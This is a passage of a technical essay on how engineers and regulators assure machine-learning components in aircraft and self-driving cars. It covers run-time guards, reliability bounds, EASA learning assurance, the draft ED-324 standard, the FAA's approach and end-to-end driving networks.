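The hardest part of the design is usually deciding when to switch. A state is recoverable if the backup could take over at that moment and keep the aircraft safe from then on. Some states are safe but not recoverable. For example, a drone flying straight at the boundary of its permitted area from ten metres away has not yet broken any rule, but it may be unable to turn in time. The guard has to switch before the drone reaches such a state, allowing for the worst command the learned controller could give before the backup takes effect.

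For a drone that escapes by turning, the guard must switch at a distance from the boundary of at least

*d* = *v* · *t* + *v*² / (*g* tan *φ*) + *e*

Here *v* is the drone's speed, *t* is the longest delay before it is fully in the turn, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *φ* is the bank angle and *e* is the largest error in the measured position. The middle term is the turn radius, which is how far the drone moves towards the boundary while turning parallel to it.

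Suppose the drone flies at 20 metres per second, the guard checks its position every 0.1 seconds, and the drone takes up to a second to roll into a 30° bank. The drone can travel 22 metres before it is fully banked, and its turn then has a radius of about 71 metres. With a position error of up to 5 metres, the guard must switch at 22 + 71 + 5 = 98 metres. At 40 metres per second the distance is about 330 metres, because the turn radius grows with the square of the speed. A real design would also have to allow for wind.

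A wide margin makes the system safer but less useful, because the learned controller can never use the space near the boundary. The guard may also intervene when the controller was about to turn anyway. If the guard returns control as soon as the drone is back across the threshold, control may switch rapidly between the two controllers, which engineers call chattering.

Verifying the backup in advance can also be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this verification. The system accepts a new command only if it can predict a safe way out afterwards; otherwise, it can carry out the last plan that passed. Mehmood and colleagues proved the method safe and used it with neural networks that steer groups of simulated F-16s. The networks occasionally gave unsafe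 commands, but the architecture prevented collisions. Like any such proof, theirs applies to a real aircraft only insofar as the aircraft moves as the model predicts.

### The ASTM standard

The standards organisation ASTM International published the first industry standard for run-time assurance, F3269, in 2017. The current version is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It applies mainly to uncrewed aircraft, though ASTM expects that parts of it may suit crewed aircraft. It covers any function that has not been through accepted aviation design assurance, including machine learning and ordinary commercial products. Its appendices include worked examples, such as a machine-learning autopilot.

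The standard adds an input manager to the four parts of Simplex, which checks incoming data for consistency before the guard or the backup uses them. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped revise the standard, all these conventional parts must have the same assurance level as the function they protect. If the function's failure could be catastrophic, the guard, the switch and the backup all need level A.

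The designers must also show that the protection covers every condition in which the learned component is meant to operate. They define these conditions by variables such as speed, altitude and sensor range. For every combination of values, there must be a guard that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the designers must build it or forbid the aircraft to operate in those conditions.

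This strict rule exposes a drawback of the whole approach. If a network could find the runway in thick fog but no conventional guard could check it there, the aircraft would still have to stay out of fog, and the network's extra ability would be of no use.

### How much a guard adds

Engineers normally cannot multiply the failure probabilities of the controller and the guard, because two fallible components tend to fail on the same difficult cases. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows that a similar multiplication is valid in a special case.

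Littlewood and Rushby had in mind the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, far too many for anyone to claim it has no faults, and was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults. For such a system, the useful number is the probability that it contains any fault that could ever make it fail. Littlewood and Rushby call a component perfect if it has no such fault.

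Let *A* be the complex channel and *B* the simple one. *A* fails on a randomly chosen demand with probability *p*<sub>A</sub>, and *B* is imperfect with probability *p*<sub>B</sub>. Because either channel can make the system safe, the system fails only if both do. A perfect *B* never fails, so

P(system fails) ≤ P(*A* fails and *B* is imperfect)

= P(*A* fails, given that *B* is imperfect) × P(*B* is imperfect)

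= *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>

The last step works because imperfection is a property of *B* that doesn't change from one demand to the next. An engineer who learns that *B* has a fault somewhere learns nothing about whether *A* will fail on the present demand. Learning that *B* had failed on this demand, however, would suggest that the demand is hard and that *A* is more likely to fail on it too.

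If *A* fails once in 1,000 demands and the probability that *B* is imperfect is 1 in 100, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. This result is conservative because it assumes an imperfect *B* fails whenever *A* does.

To use the bound, engineers must be able to estimate *A*'s failure probability from tests that reproduce the mix of situations in service, and must recognise every failure. Littlewood and Rushby consider such estimates feasible down to about 1 in 10,000. *B* must be simple enough for a claim of perfection to be credible, and a single failure in its final tests refutes that claim. The two channels should share as little as possible, and the engineers must have identified the right safety requirements, because an error in them would affect both channels.

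Assessors can never be certain that the last two conditions hold, so Littlewood and Rushby add a term for causes common to both channels. If this term is 1 in 100,000, the total in the example is about 2 in 100,000. If both channels improved to 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the common-cause term would keep the total at about 1 in 100,000.

The assessors are also uncertain about the two probabilities themselves. Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* gives a rule for this that Littlewood and Rushby summarise as multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. If assessors are 95 per cent confident in one figure and 90 per cent confident in the other, they can be at least 85 per cent confident in the product.

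In an aircraft, the controller runs continuously, so its failure rate per hour replaces *p*<sub>A</sub>. Littlewood and Rushby consider it credible that a well-verified channel has between a 1 in 100 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect. Even at 1 in 10,000, a learned controller could violate its safety requirements no more than once in 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years of continuous running, if the system is to meet the limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. This calculation makes no allowance for faults in shared sensors.

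A guard can also cause an accident by acting when it should not. On American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997, an Airbus A300 went into a series of stalls. Its designers had assumed that roll rates above 40 degrees per second must be bad data, so when the aircraft did roll that fast, a monitor reset a data bus, as it was specified to do. This blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that there is little point in demanding a perfect guard if the property it checks is a poor sign of danger.

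### A guard for a taxiing aircraft

Cofer and colleagues tested run-time assurance on a system that steers an aircraft along a runway or taxiway. Collins Aerospace and three partners built the system on Boeing's experimental Deep Taxi platform, with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. A neural network estimates the position of the centreline from camera images, and the steering control follows that estimate. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a network for this kind of task that takes images of 360 by 200 pixels and has about 100 layers and more than two million parameters.

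The guard had to keep the aircraft on the runway without stopping it too often. It used three conventional estimates of the aircraft's distance from the centreline:

| Monitor | How it estimates the distance | When the guard uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Adds up the measured velocity over time | Normally the first choice |
| Conventional vision | Detects the painted line by its edges and pattern | When satellite data are missing or less accurate |
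| Inertial sensors | Add up the measured acceleration over time | When both of the others are unavailable |

The guard used whichever estimate was most certain to predict where the aircraft would be if it had to stop, then commanded it to continue, slow down or halt. Slowing down was often better than halting because an aircraft at half the speed needs about a quarter of the distance to stop, and the network and the monitors had more time to improve their estimates. A fourth monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the training data, which helped the system resume after a temporary stop.

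The team generated two pieces of software from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness. One chose between the monitors, and the other ordered the aircraft to slow down or halt. The team also used an assume-guarantee tool to check the contracts between components. To produce failures, they trained the network badly. One version had seen only morning images and had to steer at 4 p.m., and another had seen only afternoon images and had to steer at noon. Both times, the guard intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

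Cofer's slides give no rates of failure or of unnecessary stops, so the trial shows that the design can work but not how often it does. The engineers also chose the defects used in the trial. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested Boeing's network more thoroughly by using software to search for simulated conditions that made it fail. A guard should be tested this way too. The vision monitor is a particular concern because glare or a dirty lens could mislead both it and the network, and because the system also used its estimates to correct the satellite position.

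The task made the network easier to guard, because an aircraft on the ground can stop and other sensors already measure what the network estimates. Cofer leaves open whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. He and Schumann continued this work at NASA in 2024, combining run-time monitoring of a centreline-tracking network with statistical analysis of its behaviour to help meet EASA's objectives for machine learning.

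### Learned agents on the X-62A

A more demanding trial used the X-62A, or VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified so that experimental software can fly it. DARPA reported in April 2024 that learned agents had first flown it in December 2022, and that the team had made 21 test flights by September 2023, including mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could switch the agents off, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights. In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the aircraft while the agents flew it.

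Air Force researchers had also studied how automatic guards might work in such an aircraft. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) is a hazard analysis of a network trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards for good behaviour. The network flies one aircraft in formation with another. One of the safety criteria is that the follower must stay out of a zone behind the leading aircraft, where it would meet the leader's jet wash. A monitor keeps the aircraft within the limits of its flight envelope.

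The flights showed that engineers can let learned agents control a fast aircraft at close quarters if something else is ready to take over. They provide less support for a fully automatic guard, because the final safeguard was a trained pilot who could judge the whole situation. The flights were also far too few to demonstrate a very low failure rate.

### Three conditions, of which partitioning meets one

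Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, accept that run-time assurance has worked well in aviation, but doubt that it transfers easily to learned components. They consider a guard, switch and backup at level A, and find that current aviation practice sets three conditions for the design:

1. The learned component must itself reach at least level C.
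2. The guard must correctly detect every failure condition of the learned component under all operating conditions.
3. No failure of the learned component may cause the guard to fail.

Partitioning or another form of isolation can meet the third condition in principle, but Fenn and colleagues consider it unclear whether anyone can meet the other two.

The first condition conflicts with the pure dependability perspective. Aviation practice lets designers relax a guarded component from level A to level C only if they have not already taken credit for the guard elsewhere in the design. They still need some evidence about the component, and there is no generally accepted way to establish a failure rate or an assurance level for a neural network. The Littlewood-Rushby bound leads to a similar conclusion. If the safety case gives the component no credit, *p*<sub>A</sub> has to be 1, and the bound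 in the earlier example would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the probability that the guard is imperfect.

The difficulty of meeting the second condition depends on what the guard checks. If the only dangerous failure is leaving a permitted area, the guard can check the aircraft's position without having to recognise errors inside the network. Checking whether the network has read an image correctly is much harder. A simple range check would accept a runway position that is plausible but wrong. Some monitors instead look for inputs that differ from the training data, but Fenn and colleagues point out that many of these are themselves learned. Others would have to handle unexpected cases within familiar conditions, which are hard to specify because nobody knows about them beforehand.

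Even the third condition requires more than a separate partition. Camera images usually pass through ordinary software that resizes them and adjusts their brightness before they reach the network. If the guard uses the same processed images, an error in that software can corrupt the input to both. The designers must then either raise the software to the guard's assurance level or give the guard the original images. If they give it the original images, the guard and the network may run at different speeds, and the guard may compare an output with the wrong image.

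Fenn and colleagues also examine a method from research on self-driving cars that corrects a network's output instead of rejecting it. The network draws a box around each object it detects, and conventional software then enlarges the box by an amount that depends on how well the network's boxes overlapped the real objects in development. If the overlap in service is no worse, the larger box is mathematically proven to contain the whole object. But the proof applies only to objects that the network has detected, because a pedestrian it misses completely has no box to enlarge.

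### When the guard has to see

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this is the main weakness of their approach. They divide an autonomous system into a perception part, which builds a picture of the surroundings, and an action part, which uses the picture to plan what to do. Conventional software can check a planned action against the picture, but the check is of little use if the picture is wrong. A guard for a drone in a permitted area can use conventional navigation, but a guard for a car in traffic needs the locations of pedestrians, and nobody has a reliable way to find them without machine learning.

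The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 illustrates the problem. The car had cameras, radar and lidar (a laser-based distance sensor), and it first detected the woman, who was walking a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact. The system changed its classification of her several times, between vehicle, unidentified object and bicycle, and as a result it never correctly predicted her path. A guard that checked the car's planned path against the system's output would have had no better prediction of where she was heading.

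A guard can avoid learned perception if its task is crude enough. Automatic emergency braking, for instance, needs only a simple sensor such as radar and a model of how the car brakes. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, think engineers could provide strong assurance for it in limited conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. But the braking is harsh, may be unnecessary, and could cause a rear-end collision. Emergency braking also covers only some hazards. One study sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories, and the American Automobile Association found in tests that current systems gave no protection against sideways collisions at junctions.

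Bloomfield and Rushby's first reply is to add layers. Nuclear power stations have a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps the plant within a safe range, and a shutdown system that guarantees safety. A self-driving car could similarly have a second learned system between the main one and the emergency brake. If there were a cardboard box on the road, the main system might recognise it and plan to drive over it, while the emergency brake would detect an obstacle at the last moment and stop the car abruptly. A more cautious middle system could change lanes early. The safety case would rely on this layer only to make emergency braking rare enough to be tolerable, not to prevent accidents. Evidence from ordinary testing might support this much weaker claim.

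The second reply is diversity. The middle layer could have its own sensors, or it could use the same sensors with different software and a simpler picture. For example, it might not distinguish between cyclists and pedestrians but leave a generous space around every object. Bloomfield and Rushby expect such differences to help, but they see no feasible way to show that two learned systems fail independently, and some situations may defeat both. Combining two pictures can also introduce new errors, as happened in the Uber car. Their comparison of possible designs reflects these limits:

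| Design | What safety depends on | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Learned perception and action, no guard | The learned components | None by conventional standards |
| Conventional guard that uses the learned picture | The learned perception | None, because the guard inherits errors in the picture |
| The same guard with two different learned perception systems combined | Their not making the same mistake | Weak |
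| Conventional backup guard with its own simple sensors | The backup guard | Strong where it applies, but interventions may be crude or frequent |
| Learned layers plus a conventional backup guard | The backup guard, with fewer demands on it | Strong where it applies, with less disruption |

Bloomfield and Rushby's third reply is to narrow the conditions in which each guard operates. They propose dividing a system's operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions it is designed for, into small parts called micro-ODDs. A guard for heavy traffic could combine forward-looking radar with emergency braking, while one for motorways could use cameras and conventional software to look further ahead, and reduce speed gently. Each guard would have an easier task and raise fewer false alarms. But another component has to recognise the current conditions and select the right guard, and it may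 need machine learning to do so. They think this task is simple enough to assure, but engineers would still have to demonstrate this for each system.

Other researchers are trying to build better checks for perception. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that locates features in a camera image and estimates the uncertainty of each location. The system applies a test adapted from satellite navigation, in which a receiver uses more signals than it needs and checks whether they agree. If the feature locations disagree by more than their estimated uncertainties allow, there is an error. The check is conventional, but it depends on the network's own uncertainty estimates. Fenn and colleagues warn that such estimates are hard to trust when a network is confidently wrong, as it may be with unfamiliar images.

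Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the task. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a driverless shuttle bus that would normally share the road with cars and pedestrians. On a separate, closed track, it would no longer need sophisticated learned perception, and a conventional guard could protect it.

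## Second view: certify the learned component as a module

Designers cannot always simplify a task until a conventional guard can handle it. If an aircraft carries a network because nothing else on board can find the runway in fog, the safety case has to rely on the network itself. Supporters of the second view think engineers can justify that reliance in much the same way as they do for other avionics. The engineers would write requirements for the learned component, gather evidence that it meets them, and draw a boundary around it so that the rest of the aircraft can use the result. Regulators and standards committees in Europe and the United States are working on this approach, though so far only for functions of modest criticality.

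### A frozen network as one more item

In aviation standards, an item is a piece of software or hardware with its own requirements and assurance level. A trained network can be an item because its weights no longer change. Engineers can give the weights file a version number, test it for as long as they like, and load an identical copy into every aircraft. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer add that a network's outputs reflect statistical patterns in its training data but are neither random nor unpredictable.

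The idea also fits the way engineers already develop software from models. A control engineer may design a controller as a diagram, which a programmer or a code generator then turns into code. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) proposes treating a trained network as such a design. Training then takes place before the software process begins, and the programmers only have to implement the finished network's arithmetic correctly.

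Dmitriev and colleagues compared this arrangement with the objectives of DO-178C and concluded that a frozen network can meet all those that apply at level D. Two obstacles appear at level C and above:

- Developers must trace detailed requirements to the code and the tests. In a network the weights take the place of detailed requirements, and nobody can say which function a particular weight serves.
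- Developers must measure how much of the code their tests exercise. A network's code has almost no branches, so a single random input can exercise all of it and reveal nothing about the behaviour stored in the weights.

Developers also can't avoid the problem by classing the weights as configuration data, like a platform's schedule tables. DO-178C would then require them to verify all the behaviour those data produce, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider impossible for a large network. A network can meet the level D objectives partly because DO-178C has so few requirements at that level for how software works internally. Engineers need a new kind of evidence to meet the objectives of higher levels.

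### Learning assurance

EASA calls this evidence learning assurance. Its March 2024 concept paper, which gives applicants early, non-binding guidance, defines the term as the planned and systematic work that justifies confidence in a learning process. Developers must show that they have found and corrected the errors in that process, so that the component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance. They must also show that the component generalises, meaning it performs well on data it has not seen, and that it is robust, meaning small disturbances or adverse conditions do not disrupt it.

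Engineers traditionally draw software development as a V. The left side descends from requirements through design to code, and the right side climbs back through tests at each stage. EASA adds a second V for the learning process, which turns the diagram into a W. For a network that finds runways, the work might go as follows:

1. **Requirements.** Engineers decide how accurately the network must locate the runway. They also define its operational design domain, such as the distances, lighting and types of runway it has to handle.
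2. **Data.** The team collects images that cover this domain and checks the labels. It looks for gaps and biases, then divides the images into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
3. **Training.** The team builds and trains the network and keeps enough records to show how it produced that particular version.
4. **Verification of the model.** The team measures performance on independent data and tests the effect of noise and unusual conditions. EASA also wants a quantified limit on how much worse the network could do on new data.
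5. **Implementation.** The team converts the network to run on the aircraft's computer, which is much less powerful than the machines used for training. It has to show that the conversion has not degraded the network's behaviour.
6. **Integration.** Engineers test the result on the real platform and then within the whole system.

Developers who want credit for the training software itself must qualify it by showing that it is reliable enough for the purpose. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA would prefer developers to depend on that software as little as possible and concentrate on the finished model.

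EASA has partly applied its guidance to several examples, including a visual landing system from the Swiss company Daedalean and Boeing's automatic taxiing system, but it warns that current technology may not be able to meet some of the objectives. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, notes that regulators still have no guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use.

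### What it means for a network to be correct

For conventional software, engineers rely on a disciplined process and include only the hardware and the input data in their failure calculations. For a learned component, EASA wants performance measures that engineers can use to estimate how often each type of failure occurs.

Such estimates need a lot of data. Suppose a landing network must give dangerously wrong guidance on no more than one approach in 100,000. To be 95 per cent confident of this, the team would need about 300,000 independent test approaches without such an error, because (1 − 10⁻⁵)³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Thousands of images from the same approach would count for little more than one test, because they share weather, runway and camera.

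A network can also meet its requirements and still be wrong quite often. If it processes ten images a second, it will process 600 during a one-minute approach. If it misplaces the runway in one image out of 1,000 and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error during the approach is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45 per cent. The landing system could easily ignore a single wrong position, but perhaps not twenty in a row, and glare makes such a run more likely. Engineers therefore need to specify how errors may cluster as well as how often they may occur, so that the designers of the next component know what it must tolerate.

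EASA distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as when the training data cover part of the operational design domain poorly, and developers can reduce it with more suitable data. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise, and some of it will always remain. Learning assurance deals mainly with epistemic uncertainty, while developers have to assess and mitigate the effects of aleatory uncertainty.

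The most serious objection to this approach is that it may not provide the prior confidence that Bloomfield and Rushby require. Learning assurance replaces much of the usual study of design and code with scrutiny of the data and training process. A reviewer may notice that the training set has no images of wet runways, but can't confirm that the network learned the right features from the images it had. EASA concedes that developers may not always be able to open the "black box" far enough, and provides for extra protection in such cases.

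### Where the boundary goes

Two standards organisations, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, are turning these ideas into a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983. Their joint committee, formed in 2019, includes manufacturers, regulators and universities. *SAE International and EUROCAE's ARP6983 / ED-324 (2025)*, a set of slides on the seventh draft, defines the unit to be certified, called the machine learning constituent, as one or more trained models together with the data processing they need to run. Engineers treat the constituent as a single entity for assurance.

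For the runway network, the constituent would include the software that resizes and brightens each image before the network receives it, and the software that turns the network's output into a runway position. These steps are conventional, but the network's accuracy depends on them. A team that measured performance with one resizing method could not assume the same result with another.

The boundary also marks where engineers switch from established methods to new ones:

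| Layer | Runway example | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| System | Complete landing guidance, including other sensors and displays | ARP4754B for development, ARP4761 for safety analysis |
| Machine learning constituent | Network and the processing of its inputs and outputs | ED-324/ARP6983 (draft) |
| Software items | Programs that carry out the arithmetic and image processing | DO-178C |
| Hardware items | Custom electronics that run or support the network | DO-254 |

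The new layer resembles the one that DO-297 added for integrated modular avionics, between the individual items and the aircraft system. It lets the committee leave the existing standards unchanged and gives engineers a place to check whether the network in the aircraft still matches the one they trained. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers must check this after they have put the items together, because nobody can verify it by examining items one at a time.

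A constituent may contain several items, for example when one processor prepares the images and another runs the network. It may also be only part of an item, such as a small network inside a larger program. The committee's slides treat a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. They classify supporting hardware, such as graphics processors, as subject to random failures like any other hardware.

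The boundary defines what engineers install and test, but some of the evidence comes from outside it. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. A company that buys a finished constituent therefore needs access to the supplier's records as well as the file of weights. If developers move the network to a different processor or change the development tools, EASA also expects them to work out which objectives they must meet again.

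### How far the rules reach

The first issue of ED-324 will cover only supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer, and the model's weights must stay fixed in service. It will not apply above level C or cover information security or human factors. The committee plans to cover other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in a second issue.

EASA's 2024 paper sets similar limits. EASA will initially refuse applications with level A or B items inside a learned constituent, because it has little operational experience and no accepted methods yet for some of the hardest objectives. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled training data, it will accept only level D. The paper leaves reinforcement learning for later, so neither document covers a network like the one the US Air Force researchers analysed for formation flying.

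EASA classifies systems by their authority. Level 1 systems assist people, level 2 systems work with people who can always intervene, and level 3 systems act with little or no supervision. These levels are independent of the assurance levels from A to E, so a system that only displays information could still be safety-critical if a pilot relied on it. The 2024 paper covers authority levels 1 and 2.

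### What credit remains for partitioning and guards

EASA adds that "no assurance level reduction should be performed for items within AI/ML constituents". This rule applies only inside each constituent. Engineers still use the usual standards to assign levels from the system down to the constituent, and two constituents in the same system may have different levels. Bezzecchi and colleagues interpret the rule more broadly than it is worded, to mean that a learned component gets no credit merely for being part of a larger system.

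These limits make partitioning more important. Without it, a level C network that shared a computer with a level A autopilot would have to meet level A too, and EASA would refuse it. For the same reason, a developer could not place the network inside the autopilot's program. The network would have to be a separate item, with its own partition if it shared a computer.

Partitioning is much less useful inside the constituent. Developers might isolate the image-resizing software from the network, but they could not use that isolation to give either part a lower level than the constituent's. They also could not build a level C constituent from two different level D networks by arguing that both are unlikely to fail at once. That assumption would need its own evidence in any case.

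The effect on guards is less clear. If a function needs level A, current practice may allow a learned component at level C behind a level A guard and backup, as Fenn and colleagues describe. EASA's sentence does not rule this out, because the reduction happens at system level, outside the constituent. But level C is the only level that fits, because current practice requires at least level C for the guarded component, and both EASA and the draft standard allow at most level C. A network with only level D evidence would not qualify, however good the guard. The guard would also need images from outside the constituent, because the constituent's resizing software would be at level C at most.

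EASA also lets developers use a guard, in the form of a monitor and a traditional backup system, to reduce the risk that remains when they cannot fully meet the objectives for learning assurance or explainability. They may not use it to make up for gaps in the safety assessment, and it may have to be independent of the learned constituent. Fenn and colleagues' rule against counting a guard twice suggests that developers could not use the same guard both to lower a network's level and to make up for missing evidence about it, but EASA's paper does not settle this.

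### The FAA's route

The FAA began with individual projects instead of general guidance. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) advises developers to work within existing rules where possible, start with less critical functions, and gain experience in lower-risk settings such as experimental and uncrewed aircraft. It distinguishes "learned" systems, which no longer change, from "learning" systems, which adapt in service. The first approvals will cover only learned systems.

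When a project raises a question that existing guidance does not cover, the FAA and the applicant can settle it in an issue paper, which records the problem and the means of compliance. The means of compliance is the method the applicant will use to show that the design meets the regulations. The answer applies to that case, but later applicants can learn from it.

The FAA has reservations about ED-324. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it thinks the draft places too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the finished product. At meetings with industry, it has described six characteristics for which applicants should set requirements and provide evidence:

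| Characteristic | What engineers would establish |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output matches the expected output in the development data |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its operational design domain, and what it does outside |
| Expected error | How large the error is likely to be in use, in statistical terms |
| Confidence | How good the calculated output is, as a statistical measure |
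| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly |
| Data completeness | Whether the development data cover all valid inputs |

This list is closer to a contract in Rushby's sense, because it describes what other components can expect from the network. But it has no equivalent of his graded guarantees after failures, and most of its entries are statistical. The kind of process evidence EASA wants can help show whether the measurements are trustworthy, for instance whether the test data were independent of the training data. The two approaches therefore complement each other, though applicants may have to satisfy both.

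### Recommended Cruise Level

The FAA's best-documented case is a function from Collins Aerospace called Recommended Cruise Level. It suggests the best altitude to fly at, and the pilot decides whether to follow it. A conventional algorithm can do this, but it requires a lot of computation, so Collins replaced it with a small neural network.

Collins and the FAA deliberately chose a function of low criticality. It is level D because a poor recommendation should cause at most a minor problem while a pilot is there to reject it. This let them work out what evidence a network needs without putting a flight at much risk.

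Collins first submitted a white paper that described the network's structure, its intended use and the conditions in which it would operate. The paper also explained where the training data came from, how the team selected them and which tools and settings the team used in training. It included test results to show that the network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability and the criteria for an advisory function.

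The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness regulations and recorded the method in an approved issue paper. The method applies to several of the FAA's Technical Standard Orders, which set minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment. The FAA did not relax the requirements on the grounds that the network was only one component of a larger piece of software.

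Bezzecchi and colleagues take the case as evidence that existing processes can accommodate machine learning. It supports their point at level D, but Dmitriev and colleagues had already found no fundamental obstacle there. The task was also unusually favourable. Because a conventional algorithm exists, engineers can calculate a reference answer for any valid input and compare it with the network's. They can generate as many test cases as computing time allows, including rare combinations of conditions.

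A network that interprets camera images has no such reference. People have to label the images or reconstruct the right answer from other measurements, and nobody can list every way a runway might look. Unfamiliar conditions are also harder to recognise. EASA notes that monitoring input limits is fairly easy for a few numerical inputs but much more complicated for images. Recommended Cruise Level therefore gives little indication of whether the same approach would work for perception at level C.

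### The position in December 2026

ED-324/ARP6983 has taken longer than its committee planned. A first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. *EUROCAE's Open Consultation for ED-324 (2025)* invited more comments from August to mid-September of that year, and the committee scheduled a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication for June. In its annual report that June, EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development. In late October, the working group's web page, *EUROCAE's WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, so it appears to be still unpublished in early December. Supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027, along with a study of what reinforcement learning would require.

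EASA's rules are also unfinished. On 10 November 2025 it published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which responds to the European Union's AI Act and is intended to provide detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation, but comments did not close until March 2026. EASA had still not issued its responses by 10 September, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). A second proposal is to follow and, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, will connect the general framework to existing aviation regulations.

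In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a proposed third issue of its concept paper and accepted comments until 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules and knowledge) and authority level 3. Like the earlier issues, it is guidance and does not approve any product.

In the meantime, EASA can assess individual applications by setting special conditions based on its concept papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that several manufacturers had applied this way and that EASA expected to grant the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. The summary of recent AI work that EASA prepared for the September 2026 conference includes guidance, research and proposed rules, but no approved product. For Recommended Cruise Level, public records show that the FAA accepted a means of compliance, which is a step short of approving the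 finished equipment for flight.

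## Third view: assure the trained system as a whole

EASA's approach needs a boundary around the learned component, with signals of known meaning crossing it. Some developers of self-driving cars have removed most such boundaries by training one large network to turn camera images into steering and braking commands. Supporters of the third view argue that nobody can certify such a system part by part, because its parts have no fixed jobs. They would judge the whole system by how it drives.

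### Why developers train the stages together

Conventional self-driving car software is a chain of stages. Perception finds the objects around the car, prediction estimates where they will go, and planning chooses a path. Any stage may contain neural networks, but people decide what passes between the stages, such as a list of objects with positions and speeds. NVIDIA, which supplies chips and driving software to car makers, contrasts this older approach with "end-to-end driving", in which a single model turns sensor data into a path for the car.

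The difference lies in what the training program tries to improve. Engineers can train a perception network on its own, by comparing its distance estimates with measured distances. In end-to-end training, the loss depends only on the final driving action. If *w* is a weight in the perception stage, *z* the signal it sends to the planner and *a* the action, the program calculates

∂*L*/∂*w* = ∂*L*/∂*a* · ∂*a*/∂*z* · ∂*z*/∂*w*

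From right to left, the factors are the effect of the weight on the signal, the effect of the signal on the action, and the effect of the action on the loss. The program changes the weight in whatever direction improves the driving, even if *z* becomes a worse description of the road. In a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, wrote that the gradients flow "all the way from controls to sensor inputs".

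Elluswamy works this way mainly because interfaces designed by people discard information. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), a talk to engineers, he said that modular systems have "very leaky abstractions" and that it is hard to pass on every detail of a scene, including the uncertainty of the measurements. He showed a Tesla waiting for chickens to cross a road. Small movements of a bird's legs reveal whether it is about to cross, but a planner that receives only the bird's position and speed has no data on those movements. A conventional team would have to foresee the need for that data and build a detector for chicken legs.

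He also described a large puddle that a car could avoid by entering the oncoming lane. Separate rules against driving through puddles and entering the oncoming lane are not enough to decide what the car should do, because the right choice depends on whether another car is coming and whether the view is clear enough to tell.

Errors can also build up from one stage to the next. Suppose perception measures a cyclist's position twice, a tenth of a second apart, and gets the change in position wrong by half a metre. The estimated speed is then wrong by 5 metres per second, and a prediction two seconds ahead is wrong by 10 metres. Real systems reduce such errors by averaging over many images, but each stage still relies on the previous stage's output, including any remaining errors. *Moving Forward* (2024), a review of self-driving software and hardware, lists less error accumulation as an advantage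 of using a single module.

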